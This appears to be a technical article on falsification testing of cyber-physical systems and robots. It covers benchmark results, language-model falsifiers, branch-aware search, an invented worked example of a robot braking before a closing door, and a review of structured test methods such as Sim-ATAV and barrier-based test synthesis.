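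| Pacemaker gives 8 to 15 beats in 10 s | 6 (576) | 10 (130) | 10 (201) | 0 | no result | 10 (5) |

PSY-TaLiRo used Bayesian optimization with one budget of 1,500 simulations for all the requirements on a system, so its results understate how well it could do on a single requirement. Its averages in the first and third rows also seem to include failed attempts. The third row reports one success but gives a different mean and median, which would be equal if only that success were counted.

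ForeSee's results show most clearly why relying on one tool is risky. ForeSee found violations of two requirements that random sampling never broke, but it failed every time on a third, which random sampling broke within about a dozen runs. A tester who had used only ForeSee on that third requirement might have concluded that the system was sound.

CRLFal has the strongest record among the conventional methods in these rows, with a budget of only 100 simulations per attempt, but it has no submitted result for the pacemaker. These benchmarks also allow a tool to vary an input throughout the run. In a constrained test where only the starting position and friction vary, a policy that chooses inputs step by step has nothing to control.

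### Language models as falsifiers

A language model can read the names of the parameters, which a numerical optimizer can't use. If an input is called "throttle" and the requirement limits the speed, the model can suggest full throttle before any simulation has run.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a tool built on this idea. Its prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent runs. Each run includes its score, some output values, and the moment that determined the score. The model proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

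The researchers tested the tool on 21 competition requirements in the free format, using GPT-5 mini. To save money, they stopped each attempt after 100 simulations, while the other tools had 1,500. The tool ranked first on 14 requirements, including two ties, when compared with the 2025 entries. On six requirements it found a failure in the first simulation of every attempt. A selection of the results shows how uneven it was:

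| Requirement | Language model | Random | Best 2025 tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below 120 | 10 (1.0) | 0 | FReaK, 10 (4.8) |
| Car stays below 50 for 8 s if the engine stays below 3,000 | 10 (4.7) | 10 (251) | FReaK, 10 (6.2) |
| Nested timing rule for the line of cars | 10 (17.1) | 10 (28.5) | ARIsTEO, 10 (31.4) |
| Gap regularly stays at 8 or more for 5 s | 5 (58.6) | 0 | FReaK, 10 (176.7) |
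| Magnet settles at its target position | 1 (97.0) | 10 (38.6) | FReaK, 10 (2.0) |
| Transmission stays in first gear for 2.5 s | 0 | 1 (923) | FReaK, 10 (8.7) |

The magnet result is the most striking weakness, because random sampling succeeded every time with far fewer than 100 runs. The model cannot use simple physical reasoning to predict which sequence of target positions will make the controller fail. The gear requirement was difficult because gears are whole numbers, so many different inputs get the same score, which gives the model little information.

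To measure the effect of the names, the researchers repeated the tests with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, and different prompts. Given only numbered inputs and scores, the model needed 25.2 simulations on average to exceed the 120 speed limit, and failed once in ten attempts. Given the names and the formula as well, it needed 1.4 and never failed. But on the nested timing rule for the cars, the same information reduced its successes from ten to five, probably because the extra context led it toward a plausible but wrong theory.

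Some of the success may come from recall, since the transmission benchmark has been public for about a decade and may have been in the models' training data. The experiment with the names doesn't settle this, because a familiar name could trigger either physical reasoning or recall. A newly computed test environment would give clearer evidence.

Speed and cost also limit the method. GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per round on the transmission, so a conventional search is faster when a simulation lasts a second. The larger model generally did better than the smaller one, and much stronger models are now available, so this approach can probably do better than these results show.

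For a constrained test, the sensible way to use a language model is to generate the first dozen settings, which may well include a slippery floor and a door that closes late. A numerical method can then refine the promising ones. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues propose a similar combination as future work.

### When a small change sends the robot to another door

Reactive tests are difficult for most of these methods because a small change in a parameter can change a discrete decision, which makes the score jump.

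Suppose the robot's starting position in the two-door rescue can vary by up to 20 centimetres to either side of a midline. If it starts to the left of the line, it leaves through door 1 and finishes with about 9 seconds to spare. If it starts to the right, it leaves through door 2 and finishes with about 2 seconds to spare. On the left, moving the start by a centimetre hardly changes the score, so the scores there give no sign that the margin is much smaller just across the line.

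Each method has its own trouble with the jump:

- Simulated annealing may cross to the right and then stay there. At a temperature of 1, it accepts a return to the left with probability e^(−7), less than one in a thousand. If the robot sometimes falls when it uses door 1, the search will probably never find out.
- A Gaussian process may draw a smooth slope through the jump, which gives wrong predictions on both sides. Or it may conclude that the score changes rapidly everywhere, and then it learns little from each run.
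- A surrogate that places the line a few centimetres off will predict the wrong door for every start in between.

The effect of each parameter also depends on the robot's route. If the robot leaves through door 2, the test closes door 2 behind it, and the closing speed of door 1 has no effect on the run. A search over both speeds will waste many runs varying the irrelevant one.

The score can jump even with fixed obstacles, because the robot can still choose between routes. A reactive test adds the tester's own switches, so the score can jump in more places.

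The most direct remedy is to search each branch separately. The tester first makes a batch of random runs and records the sequence of decisions in each, such as "left by door 2, found it closed, returned by door 1". Each distinct sequence defines a branch. The search for a branch starts from one of its runs and treats a change of branch as a violated condition. It can leave out parameters that have no effect in that branch, and the score is more likely to vary smoothly within a single branch.

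If there are too many branches to search equally, the tester needs a rule for dividing the budget. Shi and colleagues faced a similar problem in testing systems with several requirements, because a search tends to keep breaking the easiest one. Their *ε-greedy* rule picks a requirement at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the one that looks most promising. Their full method covered 137.7 per cent more requirements than PSY-TaLiRo. A tester could also use the ε-greedy rule to choose between branches, but should first give every branch a minimum number of runs.

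Another option is a method that allows for jumps in the score. Part-X, an algorithm in PSY-TaLiRo, divides the search space into regions and fits a separate Gaussian process in each. It assumes only that the score is locally continuous, and it can also give probabilistic guarantees. A decision tree also handles jumps because it predicts separate values for separate regions.

Some runs should test the boundary between branches, because a robot that rates two routes almost equally may hesitate or keep changing its plan. The tester can find this boundary by *bisection*. The tester takes two starting positions that lead to different doors, simulates the point halfway between them, and keeps the half whose endpoints still lead to different doors. Ten such runs narrow a 40-centimetre interval to less than half a millimetre. This works best if the simulator is deterministic. With sensor noise, the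 boundary becomes a zone in which either door is possible, and the tester should repeat each setting with several random seeds.

### Signs of a stalled search

A search that stops improving has either found the lowest score it can reach or got stuck. The score alone doesn't show which, but the log of runs usually provides better evidence.

If many different settings have exactly the same score, the score is flat. The score may depend on a discrete quantity, as with the gears, or one part of the formula may be hiding the rest. More runs won't help much until the tester changes the score or uses a ranking method.

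If the recent settings are almost identical, the search has settled in one place, and the tester should restart it from a distant setting. If several restarts end at about the same setting and score, that setting is more likely to be a real minimum. If their final scores differ widely, the result still depends on luck and the search needs more restarts.

If the search rejects most of its runs, the ranges or the handling of the conditions need attention.

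The earlier random runs provide a further check. If random sampling reached a lower score than the search method with the same number of simulations, the method doesn't suit the test or is badly configured. The competition results suggest that this happens often enough to check for it every time.

### When to stop

When to stop searching depends on how the tester will use the result. An engineer who plans to fix the system can stop at the first admissible failure in a branch, because the repair will change the scores. Someone who wants to report the worst case has to use the whole budget, even if a failure turns up in the first ten runs.

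The tester should set and record the budget before starting, because it is otherwise tempting to stop as soon as the results look good. With a budget of 1,500 simulations, as in the competition, the tester might start with 200 random runs. If these show two branches, the tester could run three independent searches of 200 runs on each, leaving 100 runs for the boundary between the branches.

A patience rule avoids wasted runs by, for example, restarting the search if the best score hasn't improved by a meaningful amount in 100 runs. That amount should be set in physical terms, such as a tenth of a second or a centimetre, because an optimizer can keep making tiny improvements for a long time.

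If the patience is too short, the search will miss real failures. ForeSee's successful attempts on the 120 speed limit took 473 simulations on average, and random sampling needed 576 to break the pacemaker's requirement. A limit of 100 runs would have ended most of those attempts too early. When a simulation takes little compute, it is better to set the patience too long than too short.

Running several independent searches also protects against one unlucky start. PSY-TaLiRo found a violation of the 120 speed limit in half of its attempts. At that success rate, four independent attempts would all miss the failure about 6 per cent of the time. The tester of a new system doesn't know the success rate, but can record how many searches reached the worst case found.

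## Worked example: a robot and a closing door

The example in this section and all its numbers are invented. A robot leaves a room through one of two doors, picks something up and has to bring it back, as in the two-door rescue. While the robot is returning, the test shuts the door it left through, so the robot has to stop and walk round to the other one.

The computed cuts don't fix how close the robot is when the door shuts, and *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis* leaves timing constraints and a connection to falsification tools to future work. Here the search varies two quantities:

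- *d*, the distance in metres between the robot and the door when the door shuts
- μ, the coefficient of friction between the robot's feet and the floor

A lower μ means a more slippery floor. A typical value for car tyres is about 0.7 on a dry road and 0.25 or less on wet or icy asphalt.

A few simplifications keep the arithmetic short. The door shuts instantly. The two doors and the floor near them are identical, so the robot's choice of door doesn't matter. The mission deadline requires a walking speed of 1.5 m/s. A robot that stops in time always finds the other door, so it can fail only by hitting the closed one. A run counts as showing the test behaviour once the door has shut in front of the robot.

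### From stopping distance to robustness

The robot needs 0.2 seconds to notice the closed door and start braking. In that time it walks 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 m.

It then brakes as hard as the floor allows. Friction can slow it by at most μ*g*, where *g* is 9.81 m/s², and the robot's mass cancels out. The braking distance is therefore

*v*²/(2μ*g*) = 1.5²/(2 × 9.81 × μ) = 0.1147/μ metres.

The robustness is the distance left between the robot and the door:

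ρ = *d* − 0.30 − 0.1147/μ.

A positive value is the gap left when the robot stops, and a negative value is the extra distance it would have needed. The formula is optimistic because a real legged robot takes steps as it slows down and would probably need more room.

In an ordinary run, the door might shut when the robot is 1.0 m away on a floor with μ = 0.6. The robustness is 1.0 − 0.30 − 0.191 = 0.509, so the robot stops about half a metre from the door. A tester who ran only this setting would see the robot pass by a wide margin.

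### A search that finds an unfair test

Suppose the tester lets *d* vary from 0.3 to 1.5 m and μ from 0.4 to 0.8. The robustness falls whenever either quantity falls, so a working search ends up at *d* = 0.3 and μ = 0.4, where the robustness is −0.287 m. The robot travels the whole 0.3 m before it starts to brake, so it hits the door at full speed.

This looks like a serious fault, but the door may have shut after the robot had committed to going through, which would make the test unfair. The tester has to decide how close to the door the robot must be to count as committed.

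One way is to simulate a *reference robot*, which has the same task and walks at the same speed but reacts as quickly as the tester can reasonably demand. If its delay is 0.1 seconds, it walks only 0.15 m before braking, and its margin is *d* − 0.15 − 0.1147/μ. At *d* = 0.3 and μ = 0.4, the margin is −0.137 m. The reference robot crashes too, so the tester should reject the setting as unfair.

Researchers who test self-driving cars make a similar distinction. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, separated avoidable from unavoidable accidents so that they could concentrate on defects in the car's planner. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, used a formula much like the one for the door. They looked at the last two seconds before each simulated collision and called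 it avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had at least 5 m of space to the side or more clear road ahead than

*v*²/(2*a*) + 1.5 metres,

with an assumed maximum deceleration *a* of 6.5 m/s². They chose these values themselves and treat the result as weak evidence that a crash exposes a correctable fault.

Their formula has no separate term for reaction time, so the fixed 1.5 m has to cover it. Leaving out the delay would change the verdict in the door example. A robot that reacted instantly would need 0.287 m to stop on the slippery floor, so it would stop 13 mm short of a door that shut 0.3 m away. The tester would then call the test fair, even though no real robot reacts instantly.

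The door also makes it harder to assign blame for a collision. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) hold a robot responsible for every collision with a stationary obstacle. That is reasonable for a wall that was always there, but a door that has just shut is also stationary when the robot hits it, and the robot may have had no chance to stop.

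### The worst case in a fair range

On the most slippery floor in the range, the reference robot needs 0.15 + 0.287 = 0.437 m to stop. The tester rounds this up to set the minimum for *d* at 0.5 m, and does not use the crash to choose this limit.

With *d* from 0.5 to 1.5 m and μ from 0.4 to 0.8, the lowest robustness is at *d* = 0.5 and μ = 0.4:

0.5 − 0.30 − 0.287 = −0.087 m.

The reference robot stops with 0.063 m to spare at this setting, so the crash is a fair failure. The system under test crashes because it takes a tenth of a second longer to react.

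| Distance *d* (m) | Friction μ | Margin with 0.2 s delay (m) | Margin of reference robot, 0.1 s delay (m) | Result for the system under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.509 | +0.659 | Pass |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.413 | +0.563 | Pass |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.009 | +0.159 | Pass |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.087 | +0.063 | Fair failure |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.287 | −0.137 | Unfair test |

The robot fails only when the door shuts late and the floor is slippery, so a tester who started from the ordinary run and changed one quantity at a time would miss this failure. Making only the floor slippery leaves the robot 413 mm to spare, and shutting the door later on the ordinary floor leaves it 9 mm.

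The 9 mm result would lead a search to try nearby settings. Keeping *d* at 0.5 and lowering μ to 0.5 gives −0.029 m, the first failure. If the search stopped there, the tester would report that the robot hits the door at about 0.54 m/s and would miss the worse crash at μ = 0.4, where it hits at about 0.82 m/s, more than half its walking speed. The shortfall in that run is 8.7 cm, which sounds minor, so a tester who cares about damage might prefer to score crashes by impact speed.

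### How easily random runs miss the failure

The robot fails when *d* is less than 0.30 + 0.1147/μ. At μ = 0.4, this covers distances from 0.5 to 0.587 m. The failing strip narrows as the grip improves, and disappears at μ = 0.1147/0.2 = 0.573. Its area is

∫ (0.1147/μ − 0.2) dμ, from μ = 0.4 to 0.573,

which equals 0.1147 × ln(0.573/0.4) − 0.2 × 0.173, or about 0.0066. The whole range has an area of 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the tester samples both quantities uniformly, about 1.65 per cent of settings fail.

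The chance that 50 independent random runs all miss the failure is 0.9835⁵⁰, or about 43 per cent. The tester would need 180 runs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure, and even then the failure found would probably not be the worst one.

Testing the four corners of the range would find the worst case in four runs, because the robustness always falls when *d* or μ falls. A real robot might break that pattern, for example by walking more slowly once it detects its feet slipping. The most dangerous floor could then be one with moderate friction, inside the range rather than at a corner.

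The failing share also depends heavily on how the tester sets the range. The fixed minimum of 0.5 m is simple but excludes many fair settings. At μ = 0.8, the reference robot can stop in 0.293 m, while the system under test needs 0.443 m. A door that shuts at 0.4 m on that floor would be a fair test that exposes the system's slow reaction, but the search excludes it because it is below the minimum.

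The tester could instead let the minimum depend on the floor and require only that the reference robot can stop:

*d* ≥ 0.15 + 0.1147/μ.

The system under test needs 0.15 m more than the reference robot on every floor, because it walks at 1.5 m/s for an extra 0.1 seconds. The fair failures therefore form a band 0.15 m wide across the whole friction range. About 13 per cent of the permitted settings now fail, and a set of 50 random runs would miss them all only about once in a thousand attempts. The worst fair robustness is −0.15 m at every value of μ. This points to the reaction time, whereas the single worst case at μ = 0.4 might have led the engineers to blame the slippery floor.

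Both calculations use the same robot. The figures of 1.65 and 13 per cent are each the share of the tester's chosen range that leads to failure, so neither is a crash rate for real doors.

### Repairing the delay

Suppose the engineers find that the robot checks its camera too rarely, and reduce the total delay to 0.1 seconds. The robustness becomes

ρ = *d* − 0.15 − 0.1147/μ.

The tester first repeats the setting that failed, *d* = 0.5 m and μ = 0.4. The robot now stops 0.063 m from the door. Every other setting in the original range (*d* from 0.5 to 1.5 m, μ from 0.4 to 0.8) has a longer distance, a better grip or both, so this is still the lowest robustness and no failure remains in that range.

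This conclusion comes from the formula, which covers every setting. Mitsch and colleagues explain that testing and simulation can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none, while a proof can rule them out only in the model. A tester with a simulator but no formula would need a statistical bound instead, and could not assume that the remaining settings are safe.

The repaired robot has little room for error. At the worst setting, an extra delay of about 0.042 seconds would use up the whole margin. A camera that occasionally took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.1 would therefore bring the crash back, and so would walking 10 per cent faster. If the delay or the speed varies in practice, it should be another search parameter.

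### When the floor is more slippery than the test

The worst case was at the lower end of the friction range. Perhaps the range ended at 0.4 because someone measured the lab floor when it was dry, but the robot will also have to work on freshly mopped tiles with μ = 0.3. The braking distance on those tiles is 0.382 m. If the door shuts at 0.5 m, the repaired robot has a margin of

0.5 − 0.15 − 0.382 = −0.032 m,

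so it hits the door again. With the door shutting at 0.5 m, failures return as soon as μ drops below about 0.328.

The repaired robot reacts as fast as the reference robot, so the reference robot also crashes in this setting, which makes the setting unfair by the tester's rule. The tester could raise the minimum distance to 0.55 m, at which the repaired robot stops with 0.018 m to spare. That would make the test fair again, but it wouldn't prevent a crash if a real door shut at 0.5 m.

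The other option is to question the speed. At 1.4 m/s, the repaired robot needs 0.14 m to react and 0.333 m to brake, so it stops 0.027 m before the door. If the deadline allows that speed, the reference robot should slow down on slippery floors too, and the crash counts as a fair failure for a robot that doesn't adapt its speed to the floor. If the deadline requires 1.5 m/s on wet tiles, the engineers have to change the deadline, the floor or the door, because a robot with this reaction time can't cope with all three.

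## Experiments that joined a structured test to a search

Experiments are needed to show whether the combination finds more failures than either method alone. A limited search of publications up to December 2026 found none in which the Caltech group or users of its software ran falsification on a test environment from the flow method. Several experiments that joined some other kind of structure to a search give indirect evidence.

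### What the Caltech group did next

The group's software, Floras, stops where a search would start, with a list of blocked moves and no physical quantities to vary.

After moving to Princeton, Badithela worked on the related problem of estimating how often a robot arm succeeds at its task. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues ran many simulations and far fewer real trials, repeated each real trial in simulation, and used the differences between the paired results to correct for the simulator's bias. This reduced the number of real trials needed for a similarly precise estimate by 20 to 25 per cent.

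That method measures average performance, while falsification searches for the worst. Suppose one robot fails at random in 5 per cent of its attempts, and another fails with every glass object and no others, with glass objects making up 5 per cent of its attempts. Their averages are the same, but a search could trace only the second robot's failures to a condition.

### Sim-ATAV: fixing the discrete choices before the search

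The experiment closest to the Caltech proposal predates it. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) describes Sim-ATAV, a framework for testing a simulated self-driving car. The researchers, from Arizona State University and Toyota, gave the car a camera, lidar and radar, a small neural network called SqueezeDet that detects cars and pedestrians in the camera images, and a simple controller that brakes when it predicts a collision. They kept the driving software basic because they wanted to evaluate the testing method rather than the car.

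Their scenarios mix continuous quantities, such as speed, with discrete ones, such as the model of a parked car. Trying every discrete combination takes too many runs, so they used a *covering array*. This is a short list of tests in which every combination of values for any *t* parameters appears at least once. The number *t* is the array's strength. With *t* = 2, four tests are enough for three parameters that have two values each, although there are eight combinations in all:

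| Test | Car model | Car colour | Pedestrian's trousers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Blue | Blue |
| 2 | A | White | White |
| 3 | B | Blue | White |
| 4 | B | White | Blue |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. Tuncali and colleagues cited studies of ordinary software in which combinations of two to four inputs accounted for more than 90 per cent of failures. They expected neural networks to have similar weaknesses, and gave an example in which a network detected both a car and a pedestrian when the car and the pedestrian's trousers were blue, but missed the car when both were white. With a different model of car and the same white colours, the network detected the car but missed the pedestrian.

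The four tests above include the setting in which the network missed the car, but omit the one in which it missed the pedestrian, a three-way combination of model B with both colours white. Covering all such combinations requires an array of strength 3, which is longer.

#### The pedestrian scenario

In the main experiment, the car drives along a straight two-lane road with parked cars on the right. A pedestrian steps out in front of one of them and crosses from right to left. The scenario has 13 parameters:

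- the car's speed, from 10 to 30 m/s, and its sideways position in the lane
- the pedestrian's speed, from 1.5 to 6 m/s
- the model of the parked car next to the pedestrian, out of five
- the red, green and blue values for the colours of that car, the pedestrian's shirt and the pedestrian's trousers

The researchers reduced each continuous range to a few values. They required the tests to cover every three-way combination of the two speeds, the lane position and the car model, because these seemed most likely to affect a collision, and every two-way combination of the rest. The resulting array had 195 tests.

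After running all 195 tests, they started simulated annealing from the test that had passed with the lowest robustness. They repeated this from other tests that had narrowly passed, with up to 300 further simulations for each requirement, and counted the additional failures they found.

| Requirement | Failures in the 195 array tests | Further failures from the search |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits nothing | 67 | 5 |
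| The camera system soon detects any visible object | 65 | 8 |
| No collision follows shortly after a sensing error | 67 | 12 |

About 34 per cent of the array tests ended in a collision. The 300 search runs added five more, but the search started only from settings that the car had already survived. For the first requirement, it started from seven such settings and found five failures. It was therefore fairly good at turning a near miss into a crash, though each crash took roughly 60 simulations to find.

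A run can break the third requirement only if it includes a collision, so it must also break the first. If the researchers checked both requirements for the same objects, the two counts of 67 refer to the same tests, and every collision in the array followed a period of bad detection. Tuncali and colleagues point out that such a sequence suggests a connection but doesn't prove that the sensing error caused the crash.

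The search guided by the third requirement also found 12 new collisions, more than twice as many as the search that looked only for collisions. Perhaps its score guided the search better because it included the sensing errors that come before a crash. But the researchers report only one search for each requirement, and simulated annealing depends on chance, so the difference could also be luck.

#### The missing baseline

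The experiment shows that the two stages can work in sequence on a realistic simulator. It includes no random sampling and no search that starts without the covering array, so it can't establish whether either stage was necessary.

Random sampling would probably have done well here. If a third of random settings also end in a crash, ten random runs have less than a 2 per cent chance of finding no crash. Almost any method will succeed in a scenario this dangerous, so success here is little evidence of a clever method's value.

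Some of the crashes may also have been unavoidable. The researchers placed the car so that it was 1.4 seconds from a collision when the pedestrian was directly ahead. At 30 m/s, the car covers 42 metres in that time, but with a friction coefficient of 0.8 it needs about 57 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. The pedestrian might have walked clear by then, so this calculation doesn't show whether any particular crash was avoidable. But the 67 collisions can't all be counted as faults in the car without a further check.

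The same group had proposed the two-stage method and studied its effectiveness in a 2018 conference paper. The 2019 experiments apply the method to new requirements without repeating a comparison with other methods, so they show little more than that it can be used for those requirements.

#### Two scenarios with search alone

Tuncali and colleagues tested two more scenarios without a covering array. In one, the car turns left at a junction while another vehicle runs a red light. Collisions are easy to produce here, but many are uninteresting because the other vehicle is too fast to avoid. The researchers therefore searched for collisions that follow a sensing error, and found one after 58 simulations. The car had estimated the other vehicle's position incorrectly, failed to predict that their paths would cross, and braked too late.

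In the other scenario, two vehicles turn left past each other and are unlikely to collide. Here the search was for uncomfortable braking. After 232 simulations over nearly ten hours, it found a run in which the car released its brakes three times within 0.4 seconds, although no collision was imminent.

In both cases, the choice of requirement directed the search away from failures the tester didn't care about, which is part of what structure does in a constrained test. This is clearer in the red-light scenario, where the requirement, without changing anything on the road, excluded crashes not preceded by a sensing error.

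### Covering arrays inside a computed test

A covering array guarantees that certain combinations of settings occur, but not how the system will respond to them. A test with a white car and white trousers may or may not make the car brake, whereas a successful run of the refuelling test always includes the low-fuel situation.

Badithela and Murray had falsification with covering arrays in mind when they developed their first method. They thought testing was hard partly because continuous movement and discrete decisions affect each other, and suggested that a method with separate levels could help.

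The two kinds of structure can also work together, because the flow method leaves some discrete choices open. Suppose the tester of the refuelling robot wants to vary these:

- four floor materials
- three ways of showing the obstacles
- three levels of lighting
- two layouts that score equally well

There are 72 combinations, but a covering array of strength 2 needs only 12 tests. This is the minimum because four materials and three ways of showing the obstacles make 12 pairs. The tester could run those 12 tests first, then start a search from those with the lowest robustness, as in Sim-ATAV. Every successful run would still show the intended behaviour, as long as the settings preserve the cuts.

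### Making the test as hard as possible at each moment

*Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications* describes a method that adjusts the test while the system is moving, whereas Sim-ATAV chooses its settings before a run. The paper's lead author is Prithvi Akella of Caltech, and Richard Murray, who also worked on the flow method, is a co-author.

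The system has to reach a goal by a deadline and stay safe the whole time:

◇[0,*T*] goal ∧ □ safe.

To measure safety, the method uses a *control barrier function*, *h*. It is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. In addition, from any state, the system must have some available action that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. As *h* approaches zero, it can fall only more and more slowly, and at zero it can't fall at all. A system that always chooses such an action therefore never becomes unsafe.

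Suppose a robot can move at up to 1 m/s in any direction, and a test agent approaches it at a speed *w* that the tester chooses, up to 0.8 m/s. The robot must stay at least half a metre away, so *h* is the gap between them in metres minus 0.5. If the robot backs away as fast as it can, *h* grows at 1 − *w* metres per second. The tester minimises this rate by setting *w* to 0.8, so the robot can still escape, but only at 0.2 m/s. If it stands still for a second when the agent is 1.5 metres away, *h* falls from 1.0 to 0.2.

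The method builds a difficulty score from such functions and picks the test that minimizes it in the system's current state. This is a game in which the tester assumes that the system will respond as well as it can. The paper proves that the chosen test can always be carried out and is the hardest one available in that state. It demonstrates the procedure in simulation and on a four-legged robot avoiding moving obstacles.

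The tester doesn't need to know anything about the controller. The paper argues that this is an advantage, because how hard a task is for a machine should not depend on the software that steers it. This makes sense for a benchmark that compares several controllers, but it can be misleading when the goal is to find one controller's worst case. That controller may pass the hardest test and fail an easier one that happens to expose its fault. A falsification search can find such a failure because it uses the robot's actual behaviour.

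The agent's move that is hardest for the robot in the current state may not be the hardest over the whole run. An agent that always moves straight at the robot may leave it an easy escape, while an agent that waits could trap it later. For systems that move in discrete steps, the paper includes a predictive version that looks further ahead.

This method could work inside a flow-based test. The cuts determine which cells a test agent must occupy at each stage, but not its exact position or speed within a cell. The paper includes a version of the method for cases in which the set of allowed tests changes over time, as the cuts do. The tester could use the barrier method to choose the agent's movements within those limits, then use falsification to vary friction and sensor delay. The paper's stated aims don't include a comparison of this kind, so it provides no evidence about what a later search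 would add.

### Starting at the edge of what the system can survive

Another way to make a test both hard and fair is to choose the starting state carefully. A *controlled invariant set* is a set of states that the system can stay in forever if the controller takes the right actions. If the set contains only safe states, a perfect controller that starts inside it can always avoid failure. If the set is also as large as possible, every controller that starts outside it can be forced into a failure. The most demanding fair tests therefore start just inside the set's boundary.

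For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the boundary is its braking distance, calculated as for the robot at the closing door. At 20 m/s with a deceleration of 8 m/s², the boundary is at 25 metres. The table shows how little the distance has to change to turn a comfortable test into an impossible one:

| Starting distance | Time available before full braking | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 1 s | Easy for most controllers |
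| 29 m | 0.2 s | Hard but possible with fast sensors |
| 25.5 m | 0.025 s | Possible only in theory |
| 24 m | None | Impossible for any controller |

The boundary is calculated for an instant reaction, so the tester should add a realistic reaction delay before sampling near it, as with the reference robot in the door example.

Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using Control Synthesis to Generate Corner Cases*, built a test method on this idea. They sampled starting states from the boundary of an invariant set and applied the method to two basic driving tasks, keeping a distance from the car ahead and staying in a lane. If a controller fails from a state inside the set, engineers know that a repair is possible, because some other sequence of actions would have kept the car safe.

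A similar calculation can guide what happens during a run, as in *synthesis-guided adversarial scenarios*. If the tester has a model of how the vehicle moves but not of its controller, an algorithm can work out which disturbances, such as errors in a distance sensor, push the vehicle towards the boundary. The search then concentrates on those disturbances. The flow method also treats the system as partly known, but it uses its model to bring out a behaviour rather than to cause a failure.

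Althoff and Lutz (2018) of the Technical University of Munich changed the traffic instead of the starting state. They began with an ordinary scene and used optimization to shrink the *drivable area*, the space the car could reach without a collision. A scene with a small drivable area leaves a motion planner few good options, so it is a promising place to start a falsification search. The area depends on the car's physical abilities and the other traffic, so the tester can calculate it without running the planner.

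These methods need a model of the continuous movement. One formula is enough for a car that brakes in a straight line, but computing an invariant set for a legged robot on a slippery floor is much harder, and the tester may have to use a rough approximation. The flow method avoids this problem by leaving out the continuous movement.

### Scenic and VerifAI: writing the scenario as a program

With Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, the tester writes the structure by hand, whereas in all the methods above an algorithm supplies it. A Scenic program might place a parked car on the right-hand side of the road and a pedestrian one to three metres in front of it, and require that the approaching driver's view of the pedestrian be blocked. Each run of the program produces a different scene that meets these conditions.

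VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems with machine-learning components, can draw scenes from such a program, simulate them and use the robustness scores to choose the next scenes. *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis* lists this pair among the leading falsification tools, alongside Breach and S-TaLiRo, which Sim-ATAV relies on.

The program guarantees that every scene satisfies the written conditions, but not that the system will do what the tester hopes to see. If the tester of the parking manoeuvre forgets one barrier, the car may be able to drive straight in, and the program won't reveal the mistake. Computing the cuts removes this risk within the discrete model.

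Scenic can also describe agents that react during a run, so it is well suited to trying the Caltech proposal. The tester would compute the cuts with Floras, write the table of blocked moves as the behaviour of a door or test agent, and declare ranges for friction, closing speed and starting position. VerifAI could then search those ranges. Someone would still have to check that the simulated doors block exactly the listed moves, but most of the remaining work is ordinary programming.

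### How much the experiments reveal

| Approach | What the structure guarantees | What the search adds | Does it isolate the benefit of combining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-based tests (Graebener and colleagues) | Every successful run shows the chosen behaviour, and a route to the goal exists | Nothing so far | No, because nobody ran a search |
| Sim-ATAV (Tuncali and colleagues) | Chosen combinations of settings all occur | Turns near misses into failures | No, because random sampling and search alone are missing |
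| Barrier-based test synthesis | The test is possible and is the hardest in the current state | An optimization at each moment takes the place of a separate search | No, because it has only one stage |
| Corner cases from an invariant set (Chou and colleagues) | A perfect controller could survive the start | Tries different points near the boundary | No, because the boundary itself defines the search |
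| Scenic with VerifAI | Every scene meets the written conditions | Uses earlier scores to pick new scenes | Not by itself, since each study needs its own baseline |

Of these experiments, only Sim-ATAV has two separate stages and a failure count for each, so it comes closest to testing the combination. Its lack of baselines is therefore the main gap in the evidence.

Structure may not always help. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Domain Knowledge* (Formica, Lawford and Menghi, 2025) notes that automated search can produce far more tests than a person could in the same time, but lacks an engineer's knowledge of the system. Several techniques try to supply that knowledge, but it isn't always enough. For instance, ATheNA's handwritten score guided the search in the right direction, but the search still never found a test that exceeded the speed limit of 120.

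A constrained test supplies a different kind of knowledge, about which decision the system must face. It should help most when a failure needs a particular sequence of discrete events as well as particular continuous values. The Caltech group has a small example in which a simulated vehicle has two modes, one for travelling between north and south and one for travelling between east and west. The tester can command it to switch modes, and it must stay out of several unsafe regions. The vehicle changes course safely after a single switch command, but if a second command comes soon after the first, it turns back in the middle of the manoeuvre and enters an unsafe region.

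This controller would seem sound in a few trials with one switch. If the search may switch at any of 100 time steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, far too many to try. If the structure requires exactly two switches, only 4,950 patterns remain, and the search can look for the most dangerous gap between the two switches. Structure could therefore make a large difference, but the tester in this example already knew that two switches were the problem.

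### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair comparison needs four groups of runs on the same system, with the same number of simulations in each:

| | Random settings | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| **Obstacles chosen without the flow method** | Neither method | Search alone |
| **Obstacles computed by the flow method** | Structure alone | Both methods |

Combining a structured test with a search is worthwhile if it beats both search alone and structure alone. If it only matches structure alone, the benefit came entirely from narrowing the settings, and the tester could sample the remaining ones at random. If it only matches search alone, the search was able to find the hard situation without the added structure.

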